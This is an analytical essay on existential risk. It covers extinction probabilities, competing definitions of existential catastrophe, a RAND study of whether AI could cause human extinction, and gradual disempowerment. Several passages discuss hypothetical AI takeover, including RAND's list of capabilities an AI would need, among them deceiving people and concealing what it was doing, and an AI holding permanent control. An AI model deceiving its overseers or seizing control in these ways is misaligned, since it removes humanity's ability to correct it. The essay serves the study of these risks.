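The chance of extinction falls as the number of women grows, with no threshold at any particular number. If women have an average of 1.1 daughters, each extra woman multiplies the chance of extinction by 0.824, whether she is the second or the fiftieth. *Extinction in population dynamics* finds a similar result for animals that live in a refuge. In a model without chance, the population always dies out below a critical refuge size and always survives above it. With random fluctuations added, the probability of extinction falls continuously as the refuge grows, and no finite refuge is completely safe.

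The model does have one sharp threshold, at an average of exactly one surviving daughter per female. *Extinction probabilities as a function of temperature for populations of tsetse* states that, for flies, extinction is certain at or below this average. The threshold is a growth rate, so a population of any size can be on either side of it. Ten women who average 1.1 daughters have an 86% chance of founding a population that lasts. Forty-one million women who average 0.98 are certain to die out eventually if the average never changes. But their expected number would take about 870 generations, more than 20,000 years, to fall to one, so they would have a long time to start having more children.

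Demographers generally put replacement fertility at 2.1 children per woman, but Cuaresma, Ito and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Threshold fertility for the avoidance of extinction under critical conditions* that fertility must exceed 2.7 to avoid certain extinction. They model a line that starts with one couple and ends when a generation has no males or no females.

The paper's simulations don't fit a sharp threshold at 2.7 children per woman. Of the 100 simulated populations with 2.1 children per woman, six survived and kept growing, which couldn't happen if extinction were certain below the threshold. A model that counts only daughters gives about a 9% chance of survival at the same fertility, so six in 100 is roughly what one would expect from a growing population that starts very small. The result shows how precarious a single family is, but it doesn't mean that a country with millions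 of families needs 2.7 children per woman, because people there can find partners in other families.

The daughters-only model leaves out the extinction vortex because it keeps the average fixed as the group shrinks. In a real group, the average may fall as numbers fall, because of inbreeding or because people can't find partners. Below some size, it may drop under 1, making decline more likely than growth. That size would be a real tipping point, though some groups below it would still survive by chance and some above it would die out. It would depend on the survivors' food, medicine and contacts, so it would not correspond to any fixed death toll.

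### When everyone faces the same disaster

The assumption that lines fail independently is the weakest part of the calculation. It suits individual misfortunes such as infertility or a fall from a cliff, but a drought or an epidemic can strike every family in a settlement at once. If fifty women average 1.1 daughters and their settlement also faces a 5% chance of a disaster that would kill everyone, their chance of extinction rises from 0.006% to slightly more than 5%. Adding another thousand women wouldn't bring it below 5%.

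Splitting up would help. If the women lived in two settlements, each with an independent 5% chance of destruction, the chance of losing both would be 0.25%. The smaller settlements would be more exposed to ordinary bad luck, but with 25 women that extra risk is under 1%. This is what Moore and Smith disagreed about. A thousand people spread over ten islands might be safer than five thousand in one valley, unless the same disaster could reach all ten islands.

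*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defence against extinction. People may prevent a catastrophe, they may respond to it before it becomes global, or some of them may be resilient enough to survive it and recover. The probability of extinction is *p* = *c* × *g* × *e*, where *c* is the chance that a catastrophe begins, *g* the chance that it then becomes global, and *e* the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. If *c* is 10%, *g* is 20% and *e* is 1%, then *p* is 0.02%, or one in 5,000.

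The number of deaths is only part of what makes *e* large. To kill everyone directly, a disaster has to reach submarine crews, isolated peoples and anyone in a shelter. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think this could happen in three ways: the harm might be everywhere people could live, people might carry it wherever they go, or an agent might deliberately hunt for survivors. Such an agent could anticipate where people would hide, and AI is one of their examples. They consider it too unlikely that a disaster would reach everyone by chance.

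A disaster can also cause extinction without directly killing everyone. It might damage the environment so badly that survivors can't feed themselves, or destroy some ability that society needs in the long run. A nuclear war could do either. The survivors might starve in a long nuclear winter, or they might live through it, never rebuild, and die centuries later in some other catastrophe that an advanced civilisation could easily have avoided.

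It is hard to draw a clear line between losing an ability that humanity needs to survive and suffering damage that it could live with, partly because small risks add up over long periods. If a diminished humanity faced a 1% chance of a fatal shock each century, it would have about a 63% chance of dying out within 10,000 years. Whether the original disaster caused the extinction would then depend on how much of the later risk one attributes to it. Two catastrophes in quick succession raise the same problem, since together they might kill everyone when neither would have alone.

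### RAND's test of extinction by AI

In 2025 Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, researchers at the American think tank RAND, examined whether AI could cause human extinction in the strict sense. Vermeer describes their approach in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They looked for a counterexample to the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat". They expected the hypothesis to hold because humans are so adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed.

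The team counted only the death of every human as extinction, not a collapse of society or a global catastrophe. They asked whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try. Under this standard, the number of survivors matters. Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he believes that even a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population.

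The researchers examined nuclear war, pandemics and the deliberate heating of the planet, and reached a different conclusion on each. They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, because some people would probably survive even if every warhead were used. They could not determine whether extinction by pandemic was likely but could not rule it out, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* (2025). Vermeer's article is a little firmer and calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat, with isolated communities as the main obstacle to extinction.

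The team took deliberate heating most seriously. The report calls it a true extinction threat and a "potential falsification of our hypothesis", although it adds that it is unclear how AI might help bring it about. Vermeer distinguishes this from ordinary climate change, which he thinks people could survive by moving, if necessary to the poles.

The researchers concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

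- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping it and concealing what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating without humans to maintain it.

In their view, an AI that lacked any one of these four capabilities would fail, and none of the scenarios could happen by accident. The last is demanding because the survivors of the initial disaster would be scattered, so the AI would have to keep pursuing them after the people who ran its power stations were dead. Vermeer still thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

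The study makes a good case that killing everyone is much harder than killing most people. It gives less support to the broader idea that AI is unlikely to cause extinction, because three familiar dangers are a small sample of what a very capable adversary might think of, and an adversary could combine them. The Sociable reports that RAND also warns that even a viable surviving population could face a high risk of extinction, because it would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe. That warning is hard to reconcile with treating a few thousand survivors as enough.

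Critics of the study raise the more basic objection that an AI could take control without killing everyone, or even most people. Conquerors rarely kill most of a population. When German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam in 1940, they killed around a thousand people, and the Netherlands, a country of about nine million, surrendered. An AI with lasting control could take centuries over anything else it wanted to do. It could keep human workers until it had machines to replace them, and it wouldn't have to hunt for scattered survivors during a collapse. If its control were permanent, the point of no return could come while nearly all of the world's 8.2 billion people were still alive.

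This reply weakens RAND's conclusion but does not show that extinction would follow. The AI would still need a reason to kill people, or goals incompatible with their survival, and some conquerors keep their subjects alive indefinitely. It would also have to keep power for as long as the killing took. If people had a realistic chance of regaining control after fifty years, the AI would have a deadline, and the difficulty of reaching the last survivors would matter again.

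## Existential catastrophe as the loss of most of the future's value

Extinction in the strict sense happens when the last human dies, but most of the future's value may be lost much earlier. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and watches everyone so closely that nobody can rebel. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up enough ash to stop farming for decades, and no humans survive.

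If an existential catastrophe has to be an extinction, this one happened when the volcano erupted. Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer to say it happened when the regime took power, because from then on it was only a matter of time before something killed everyone. The date matters in practice because someone who thinks the eruption is the catastrophe might stockpile food, which would only keep people alive under the regime for longer.

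Cotton-Barratt and Ord like that the extinction-only definition is natural and easy to understand, but they look for another because it misses cases like this. Greaves moves beyond her extinction-based definition for much the same reason. Under a wider definition, counting survivors is no longer enough to tell whether a catastrophe is existential. Someone has to judge what the future would have been worth and how much of that value remains.

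Bostrom's definition fits the volcano case, since the regime permanently and drastically destroys humanity's potential. Cotton-Barratt and Ord then change the case to give humanity a slight chance of escape. This regime still seems to be an existential catastrophe, because we have the same reasons to prevent it. But if we call it one and people later escape, the loss turns out not to have been permanent.

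They say the problem is that "potential isn't binary". The regime greatly reduces humanity's prospects without eliminating them. They define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a good future is worth 100 points, every other future is worth nothing, and the good future was certain until the regime arrived. If the regime leaves a 2% chance of escape, it cuts expected value from 100 to 2.

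If the regime then crushes the last resistance, the remaining 2 points of expected value disappear. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count this as another existential catastrophe, because it destroys most of the expected value that was left. If the resistance wins instead, expected value returns to 100. They call that an existential eucatastrophe, after Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. On this account, the takeover was an existential catastrophe even if people later escape it. Awkwardly, the same label applies to the takeover, which removed 98 points, and to the defeat of the resistance, which would remove only 2.

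### Greaves's definition

Greaves turns the idea into a formula. An event *C* is an existential catastrophe if

*E*[*V*, *p*] − *E*[*V*, *p*<sub>*C*</sub>] > *α*(*E*[*V*, *p*] − *E*[*V*, *p*<sub>*X*</sub>])

- *V* is the value of each way the world could turn out, and *E* stands for expected value.
- *p* is the set of probabilities that someone's evidence supports at a given time.
- *p*<sub>*C*</sub> is the same set, adjusted on the supposition that *C* happens.
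- *X* is the immediate but painless extinction of humanity, and *p*<sub>*X*</sub> is the set adjusted for that.
- *α* (alpha) is a large fraction, less than one.

The left side is the expected value that the event removes. The bracket on the right is the expected value that instant, painless extinction would remove. An event is therefore an existential catastrophe if it removes more than a fraction *α* of the expected value that extinction would remove.

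Greaves uses extinction as the baseline to leave out value that doesn't depend on us, such as the pleasures of aliens we will never meet. Suppose the universe is worth 600 points, of which 500 come from such aliens and 100 depend on humanity. An event that lowers the total to 530 removes about 12% of the universe's value, but 70% of the part that depends on humanity. Because the formula compares differences, it also works without a natural zero. Similarly, the temperature halfway between freezing and boiling is the same whether we calculate it in Celsius (50 °C) or Fahrenheit (122 °F), even though the two scales put zero in different places.

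What counts as an existential catastrophe then depends on *α*. Greaves says its value is "somewhat vague or arbitrary", which she considers appropriate because the concept of existential catastrophe is vague or arbitrary in the same way. She suggests 90% but says 50% would also be reasonable.

### When the label flips

Whether some events count as existential catastrophes depends on which *α* in that range is used. Suppose an AI system takes control of the world, and people have a 30% chance of regaining control and getting back the future they would otherwise have had. If they fail, the future will be no better than extinction. The takeover removes 70% of expected value, so it is an existential catastrophe if *α* is 0.5 but not if *α* is 0.9. The table shows the results for different chances of reversal.

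| Chance of full reversal | Expected value lost | *α* = 0.5 | *α* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | Existential | Existential |
| 9% | 91% | Existential | Existential |
| 11% | 89% | Existential | Not existential |
| 30% | 70% | Existential | Not existential |
| 49% | 51% | Existential | Not existential |
| 51% | 49% | Not existential | Not existential |

With *α* at 0.5, a takeover stops counting as an existential catastrophe when the chance of reversal passes 50%, and with *α* at 0.9 it stops at 10%. These thresholds are exact, but nothing special happens in the world at either one, and nobody could estimate humanity's chance of overthrowing an AI to within two percentage points. If the chance of reversal is between 10% and 50%, two people could agree on every fact and value and still disagree about the label because one set *α* at 0.5 and the other at 0.9.

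The example assumes that a lasting takeover leaves nothing of value. If *r* is the chance of full reversal and *s* is the share of the future's value that survives under permanent AI rule, the expected loss is (1 − *r*)(1 − *s*). With a 30% chance of reversal and a fifth of the value surviving, the loss is 56%. If two fifths survive, it is 42%, and the takeover no longer counts as an existential catastrophe even at a threshold of 0.5. *s* can also be negative. If life under the AI were as bad as the lost future would have been good, *s* would be −1 and the loss, with the same chance of reversal, would be 140%, which is worse than extinction.

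The formula therefore combines two questions that people usually ask separately, how much of the future's value is lost and how permanent the loss is. It assigns the same loss to a regime that lasts forever and preserves 30% of the future's value as to one that preserves nothing but has a 30% chance of falling. Someone who strongly prefers the certainty, or the gamble, will object to treating them alike. Greaves allows for this, saying that people who reject expected value can substitute their preferred way of weighing uncertain outcomes.

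In her preferred version, Greaves adds the word "permanent". She imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them all. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal after 2200. With enough victims, this would reduce expected value by as much as extinction would, so without "permanent" the definition would include it. Greaves admits the case is unrealistic, but would exclude it to keep attention on the dangers that worry researchers, which lower welfare across the whole future. In this sense, the takeover with a 30% chance of reversal still causes a permanent loss, because as seen from the day it happens, the outlook is worse for every later date.

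### Why "potential" doesn't avoid the problem

Bostrom and Ord define existential catastrophe in terms of lost potential, which may seem to require no probabilities. *The Precipice* leaves the meaning of "potential" open. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a post for Convergence Analysis, quotes Ord's statement that he deliberately does not define how the set of possible futures determines our potential. Greaves considers several ways to define that relationship.

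Potential might mean the value of the best future that is still possible. Greaves tests this reading on a global dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humans die out, but has about a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best future is still possible, so on this reading humanity has lost no potential. Taken literally, the reading would mean that almost nothing counts as an existential catastrophe, because physics always leaves a tiny chance that random fluctuations will reverse the loss, even after extinction.

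Potential could also mean the expected value of the future if humanity does the best it can from now on. But researchers worry about permanent dictatorships because people may not do the best they can, and this definition excludes that possibility. Greaves concludes that the only good way to understand potential is simply as expected value, in which case it is less confusing to say "expected value".

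The 1% case also makes it hard to draw a clean line. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which classifies the ways people might lose control of AI, treats existential catastrophe as a "natural boundary" between its strict and bounded categories. The strict category covers events from which society could never recover, whatever anyone did. Read literally, this excludes the dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling, which Greaves counts as an existential catastrophe. The boundary is sharp only if recovery is treated as either possible or impossible, an assumption Cotton-Barratt and Ord had set out to avoid.

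### Causing a catastrophe and learning of one

A definition based on probabilities also has to distinguish events that ruin the future from events that reveal it is already ruined. Greaves illustrates this with a case she calls Secret Lock-in. A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for almost everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to win within their lifetimes. Only an inner circle knows that the dictators have powerful AI technology that makes their rule permanent, until one day everybody finds out.

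It seems natural to call the takeover the catastrophe and the discovery only terrible news. Whether the formula gives the same answer depends on how we adjust the probabilities. Suppose that before the discovery, the public's evidence gives a 10% chance that the regime is permanent, and that a free future is worth 100 points and a permanent dictatorship is worth 0. The expected value is then 90.

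One method, conditioning, uses the probabilities people should assign once they learn that the discovery has happened. They should then be almost certain that the regime is permanent, so expected value falls from 90 to nearly zero, and the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe. The other method, counterfactual imaging, is based on what would follow if the discovery were to happen. Finding evidence of a lock-in doesn't cause one, so the chance that the regime is permanent stays at 10% and expected value stays at 90. In the other 90% of cases, the evidence is assumed to be misleading. If the news led the resistance to give up, that would be included under imaging, because it would be an effect of the discovery.

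The choice between conditioning and imaging is familiar from Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she expected you to take that box and leave a smaller sum beside it. Leaving the smaller sum is strong evidence that the million is there, but does not cause it to be there. You should leave the smaller sum if you evaluate your options by conditioning, but take both if you use imaging. Greaves prefers imaging for her definition, though she thinks someone could reasonably accept that the discovery is a catastrophe. She argues that accepting this would not lead anyone to waste effort, because there is probably no way to make the bad news less likely without also making good news less likely.

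Even with imaging, whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe can depend on how much of the truth its description includes. On the same figures, the public would have expected the takeover, described simply as a takeover, to destroy only 10% of the future's value, which is too little to count at either value of *α*. Described as a takeover by dictators whom nobody can ever remove, it destroys all of that value. Whether it counts also depends on who is judging, as Greaves accepts, and the inner circle has evidence that the public lacks.

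One could avoid this by using objective chances, which do not depend on what anyone knows and which Cotton-Barratt and Ord had in mind. Greaves points out that if physics is deterministic, the objective chance of what actually happens is always 100%, so one would need a looser kind of chance, the kind that gives a tossed coin even odds of landing heads. President Kennedy used something like it when he put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". But then someone has to choose which level of description sets the chances, and psychology and chemistry, for instance, might give different ones. Greaves leans towards using evidence instead, but does not claim to have settled the matter.

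A definition could also depend only on how much value an event turns out to destroy, not on probabilities. Greaves calls this reasonable but notes an odd consequence. Helping a stranger across the road might change who is later born, and one of those people might become a permanent world dictator. Helping the stranger would then count as an existential catastrophe, even though nobody could have foreseen the result.

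### Compared with what future?

One complaint in an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* is that Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition "just transfers all the burden" onto the word "value". Another worry raised there is that the definition can count the loss of a long shot as an existential catastrophe. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of settling the galaxy, which would be worth 1,000 times as much as a good future on Earth, and will otherwise have the good future on Earth. An event that rules out settling the galaxy destroys about 91% of expected value, so it is an existential catastrophe even if *α* is 0.9. Yet billions of people would go on living good lives, having lost only a very unlikely possibility.

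One participant doubted that this should be called a catastrophe. Another replied that it is exactly the sort of case Bostrom had in mind. Ord seems to agree with the reply. He writes that if our potential greatly exceeds the current state of civilisation, simply locking in that state would be an existential catastrophe, and gives the example of irrevocably giving up further technological progress.

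The size of a loss also depends on what one expected beforehand. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) suggests, as an illustration, that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, but that a surviving future would be only 10% as good as the best feasible one. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the best. If a world government locked in a future worth 5% of the best, the loss would be 95% measured against the best feasible future. Greaves proposes measuring it against what humanity could expect, which makes the loss three points out of eight, or 37.5%. Because that is less than half, the lock-in would not count as an existential catastrophe on her measure.

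According to Cotton-Barratt and Ord, Bostrom's definition compares us with the most optimistic potential we could reach, which implies that merely failing to achieve something wonderful is a catastrophe. On Forethought's figures, most futures in which humanity survives would be catastrophes under this definition. Forethought uses the same figures to argue about priorities, since removing the whole 20% risk would gain 2% of the value of the best future, while making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 72%.

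*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the same organisation, objects to giving one threshold so much importance. In its main example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove the danger, but would lock in more authoritarian rule and make the future 5% worse at every later date. If a surviving future is worth 100 points, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. A person who cared only about preventing existential catastrophes would still choose the government, because a 5% loss is far below *α*, and would lower the expected value by four points.

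Bostrom has conceded that the concept is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if they vary continuously. The paper calls this sharp division Dichotomy and considers several arguments for it. Any reasonably good civilisation might keep improving until it was close to the best. Value might have an upper limit that a merely pleasant future would nearly reach. Or the best uses of resources might be so good that all others are close to worthless by comparison.

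The paper finds none of these arguments persuasive. An immortal dictator might learn what is valuable and not care. Even if there is a limit to how good a future can be, there doesn't seem to be one to how bad it can be, so bad futures could still vary enormously. Different groups might also divide space between them, with some using their share well and others badly, so the total value could fall almost anywhere between the extremes. This last objection seems the strongest because it doesn't depend on which theory of value is correct.

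Even if dichotomy held, the choice of *α* would still matter. The takeover with a 30% chance of reversal has only two possible outcomes, a full recovery and a worthless future, and it is still a borderline case. The paper proposes paying attention to all "grand challenges", meaning events where our decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. That would include the world government. The 0.1% threshold is also a number somebody chose, but an event just below it would involve a much smaller loss than one just below 50% or 90%.

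### If extinction is not very bad

Greaves measures every loss against extinction, so the events that meet her definition are terrible only if extinction would be terrible. For simplicity, she assumes that it would be, but she acknowledges that people dispute this. Some hold that failing to create future people harms nobody. Others give so much more weight to suffering than to happiness that an empty world may look better than a populated one. Still others think humans harm animals so much that our early extinction would be an improvement.

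The formula gives strange results for anyone who holds such a view. If extinction would make no difference to expected value, the right side is zero, and any event that makes the future even slightly worse is an existential catastrophe. If extinction would be an improvement, the right side is negative, so an event that changes nothing counts as an existential catastrophe but extinction does not.

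Greaves notes that people who think extinction would not be so bad are still likely to want a word for disasters such as a permanent totalitarian takeover, so they would need another benchmark. Those who hold the view because humans harm animals, for example, could count only the value of human lives when setting the benchmark. She doesn't develop one for every such view, because the right benchmark would depend on why someone thinks extinction would not be so bad.

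Human extinction may also fail to be an existential catastrophe because another species that Greaves would accept as a successor might evolve. An EA Forum commentary on Greaves's paper estimates only about a 0.05% chance that a repeat of the disaster that killed the dinosaurs would be existential. Its formula assumes that evolution has a billion years to produce another intelligent species and would take 132 million years on average. That average is little more than a guess, since a species of our intelligence has appeared only once in the history of life. But if it were roughly right, an asteroid could kill every human being without causing an existential catastrophe.

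### Whose values?

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that any definition based on lost value ties the field to the values of a particular group. In their view, the dominant approach combines three uncommon beliefs: that we should explore ways of living beyond the human, that we should maximise total well-being, and that the distant future matters more than anything else. They cite a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. They posted an earlier version of the paper in 2021, while working at Oxford and Cambridge institutes that study these risks.

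Their most telling example is a society that lives sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's definition puts this in the same class as near-term extinction in a nuclear war, because humanity never reaches technological maturity. Yet many people would be glad for their descendants to live like that.

The obvious defence is that newer definitions leave "value" open. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say it refers to whatever we care about, so someone who prizes equality or freedom can count those as value. Cremer and Kemp reply that, in practice, researchers interpret it through visions of settling space, as in the last chapter of *The Precipice*. They add that leaving the term open may also hide a researcher's values, whereas Bostrom's explicit commitments are at least easy to see and reject.

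Cremer and Kemp also find Ord's advice circular. Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe and only then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion about what its potential is. But people can't tell whether they have protected their potential before they know what it is. Cremer and Kemp concede that an asteroid strike would eliminate many good futures on almost any view, so some work could begin at once. The problem is harder when protecting one future endangers another. For example, people who want to overcome the limits of human biology think slowing down technology threatens our potential, while others think speeding it up does.

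Finally, Cremer and Kemp ask how severe the destruction has to be and how likely it is to be permanent. They complain that the definitions are too ambiguous for anyone to repeat a risk assessment and get the same result. Greaves's formula partly addresses this complaint because it specifies which numbers an assessor has to supply, though not their values.

Greaves sees no clear advantage in a purely descriptive definition over a value-based one, or vice versa. She argues that people who disagree about values will still disagree whichever definition they use. They may dispute which events are existential catastrophes under a value-based definition, while agreeing that such catastrophes would be terrible, whereas under a descriptive one they may agree on the list of events but dispute how bad each would be.

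The descriptive approach does seem better for comparing probabilities, though. Suppose one researcher puts existential risk at 10% and another at 3%. If the first counts the billion-year society as a catastrophe and the second counts it as a success, they are estimating the chances of different events. Averaging their estimates would not be useful, and new evidence about AI might not bring them closer together.

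Cremer and Kemp recommend studying the chances of extinction and of global catastrophe separately from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. They accept that the two will sometimes overlap and that risk analysis will always involve some judgement. Their proposal makes estimates of extinction easier to compare, but someone still has to decide which other futures are bad enough to prevent. If a regime would last until a volcanic eruption, a researcher who studied only extinction could recommend preparing for the eruption but could not say whether the regime itself should be prevented.

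As a compromise, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats existential catastrophe as several distinct endpoints instead of a single scale of damage, and gives separate probabilities to human extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. Two researchers could then agree on how likely each is without agreeing on which would be worst. Extinction keeps its strict sense, collapse means the permanent loss of "sufficient capacity", and disempowerment means the permanent loss of "meaningful influence" and of any way to restore it. Researchers who use these categories don't have to put a value on the whole future, but they do have to decide how much capacity is sufficient and how much influence is meaningful.

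## Losing control without dying out

Permanent disempowerment is the hardest existential catastrophe to put a date on, because nobody has to die and people may hand over control through thousands of decisions that each look sensible. A government that takes AI advice on interest rates still has its authority, as does a court that uses AI to draft its rulings. At some point beyond these cases, people can no longer change what the machines do, but it is hard to say where.

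### Sudden and accumulated catastrophes

Kasirzadeh's paper on the two types of AI existential risk contrasts a sudden catastrophe with one that builds up. On the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt event, usually caused by a superintelligence, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Researchers usually treat many of these disruptions, such as disinformation and job losses, as social problems. Kasirzadeh cites Ord as an example of the conventional view because he defines a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" rather than a series of events that add up to something bad.

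Her main example is set in 2040. AI assistants run much of daily life, and even mirrors and fridges are online. Faked videos and personalised propaganda have made sensible public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use networks of hacked devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens. Democracies watch their citizens almost as closely as dictatorships do, and people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. The global economy has split into a Western bloc and a Chinese one.

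Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents at once. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse. People riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Conditions are now so volatile that AI systems with minor faults start to fail badly in hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may collapse for good.

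Kasirzadeh borrows the idea of a critical threshold from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. A disturbance spreads through connections between the parts and grows as failures reinforce each other. Past a critical threshold, even a small disturbance can change the whole system abruptly, as a glass under increasing pressure suddenly shatters. A cyberattack that pushes a fragile society past the threshold might cause only a miserable few weeks in a healthier one. Whether an attack crosses the threshold therefore depends on how fragile society has become as well as on the size of the attack. Kasirzadeh doesn't say where the threshold lies. In a footnote, she suggests that setting one would require risk assessment, historical evidence, expert consensus and regular monitoring, and she leaves that to other work.

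Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from the others, so individual failures did not prompt stricter rules, and the system looked sound until reserves were too low to absorb a shock. If society likewise absorbs every shock until it is close to collapse, the serious AI accident that some people hope will frighten governments into acting may come too late. Vredenburgh suggests testing society's resilience directly, much as central banks now stress-test banks, though nobody has yet worked out how to do this for AI.

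One objection to Kasirzadeh's scenario is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Greater connection explains why a collapse might spread, but it doesn't explain why the collapse would last. Most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years. Unless something prevents the survivors in her scenario from rebuilding, the collapse would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

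### How people could stop being needed

Kasirzadeh's scenario builds up slowly, but it includes an event that can be dated, the cyberattack. In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues described a process that needs no such trigger, which they called "gradual disempowerment". They argued that institutions serve people partly because they need those people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. This gives people some power even where they have few rights, since a dictator whose soldiers refuse to shoot may fall. If machines did all these jobs better and more cheaply, people would lose that power even if no one set out to take it. A state that raised its revenue from AI companies and kept order with automated police would have less reason to care whether its citizens were healthy or content.

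*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises how the argument applies to three parts of society. In the economy, people lose their jobs and then their part in economic decisions. In culture, AI produces most of what people read and watch, and may exploit their weaknesses. In politics, AI runs an effective bureaucracy that gives citizens no real way to take part. All of this can happen without any AI system disobeying anyone. Losses in one area can also cause losses in another. People without incomes have less political influence, and people who get their opinions from AI may vote to give it more power. Competition adds pressure to hand decisions to AI, because a company that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that doesn't.

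Some defenders of the argument compare humanity's future position to the British monarch's. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has no say in how much they collect or how the government spends it. Critics reply that British kings lost their power through open conflict, in which Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. The monarchy shows that formal authority can outlast real power by centuries, but it is a poor example of people failing to notice the loss.

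Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a similar complaint about the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues. They include feedback that makes the danger worse, but none that slows it down. People in them hardly resist, although new technology has often provoked revolts. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička expects conflict between people whose living depends on AI and people who have lost their work or independence to it, and thinks that fear of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives. He also doubts that the whole world would follow one path. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party controls China's economy more tightly.

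These are good reasons to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but they don't show that people would win. Jedlička himself says the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI-equipped security forces could hold off a revolution, and a failed revolt might give those forces a reason to tighten control. Regional differences could leave some countries under human control, but only if countries that gave more power to AI didn't come to dominate the rest.

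Critics also argue that if AI systems reliably do what their owners want, people can use them to invest, lobby and negotiate on their behalf. Most people might still lose their influence, but to other people. If the systems don't do what their owners want, the problem is the familiar one of AI with the wrong goals. Defenders answer that ownership depends on a state that enforces it, and that someone who lives entirely on investments can't earn back lost savings as a worker can. They add that an AI system working for a ministry may serve the ministry's interests rather than the minister's. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* goes further and treats this loss of influence as the default outcome even if developers work out how to make AI follow its users' wishes.

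I find it hard to settle this without knowing what "what their owners want" includes.

### Three things humanity can lose

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, by Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki, calls extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment a "family of endpoints". They are, respectively, the loss of survival, of civilisation's capacity and of human influence, and a single disaster may cause more than one.

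They argue that the number of deaths can't measure how bad such an outcome is. A permanent takeover reaches one of the endpoints even if it kills nobody, whereas the war that kills 99% of people reaches none if the survivors rebuild a free civilisation.

Slow disempowerment also affects how researchers should add up probabilities. Let *c* be the chance of an AI catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, *q* the chance of avoiding all three endpoints if it happens, and *d* the chance of reaching an endpoint without any such catastrophe. The total existential risk from AI is then

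*c*(1 − *q*) + *d*

Suppose *c* is 10%, *q* is 80% and *d* is 5%. The catastrophe contributes 2% and the slow route 5%, so someone who considered only dramatic disasters would miss most of the 7% total risk.

Multiplying the chances of avoiding each endpoint is reliable only if the endpoints are independent. If humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding each of the three, multiplying gives a 73% chance of avoiding them all, but the true figure could be anywhere from 70%, if no two endpoints ever occur together, to 90%, if all three always do.

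The Sienickis represent human influence as a number from 0 (none) to 1 (strong), but they don't say how to measure it. They distinguish how much influence people have now from how likely they are to keep or regain it. A patient under anaesthetic has no control over the operation but expects to wake up. Similarly, people could delegate a great many decisions to AI without being disempowered, as long as they could still change its objectives or replace it.

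The Sienickis' framework also leaves open how influence is shared among people. If twelve people controlled all the AI in the world and nobody else had any say, humans would still be steering civilisation. Whether humanity had lost its influence would depend on whether the twelve could count as acting for everyone, which can't be determined from a single number. Responding to a different paper, Vredenburgh suggests that people might survive alongside AI but lose so many resources to it that their lives became about as bad as extinction. This is another possible gap, because wellbeing is not one of the Sienickis' three dimensions. Their framework would capture this outcome only if poverty also destroyed people's influence or civilisation's capacity.

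### From lost control to extinction

Some people who warn about disempowerment expect it to lead to extinction. Krueger (2026), one of Kulveit's co-authors, writes that humanity could be "completely disempowered and go extinct", quickly or gradually, and thinks this may be more likely than not. But people can survive without power, so extinction would need a further cause.

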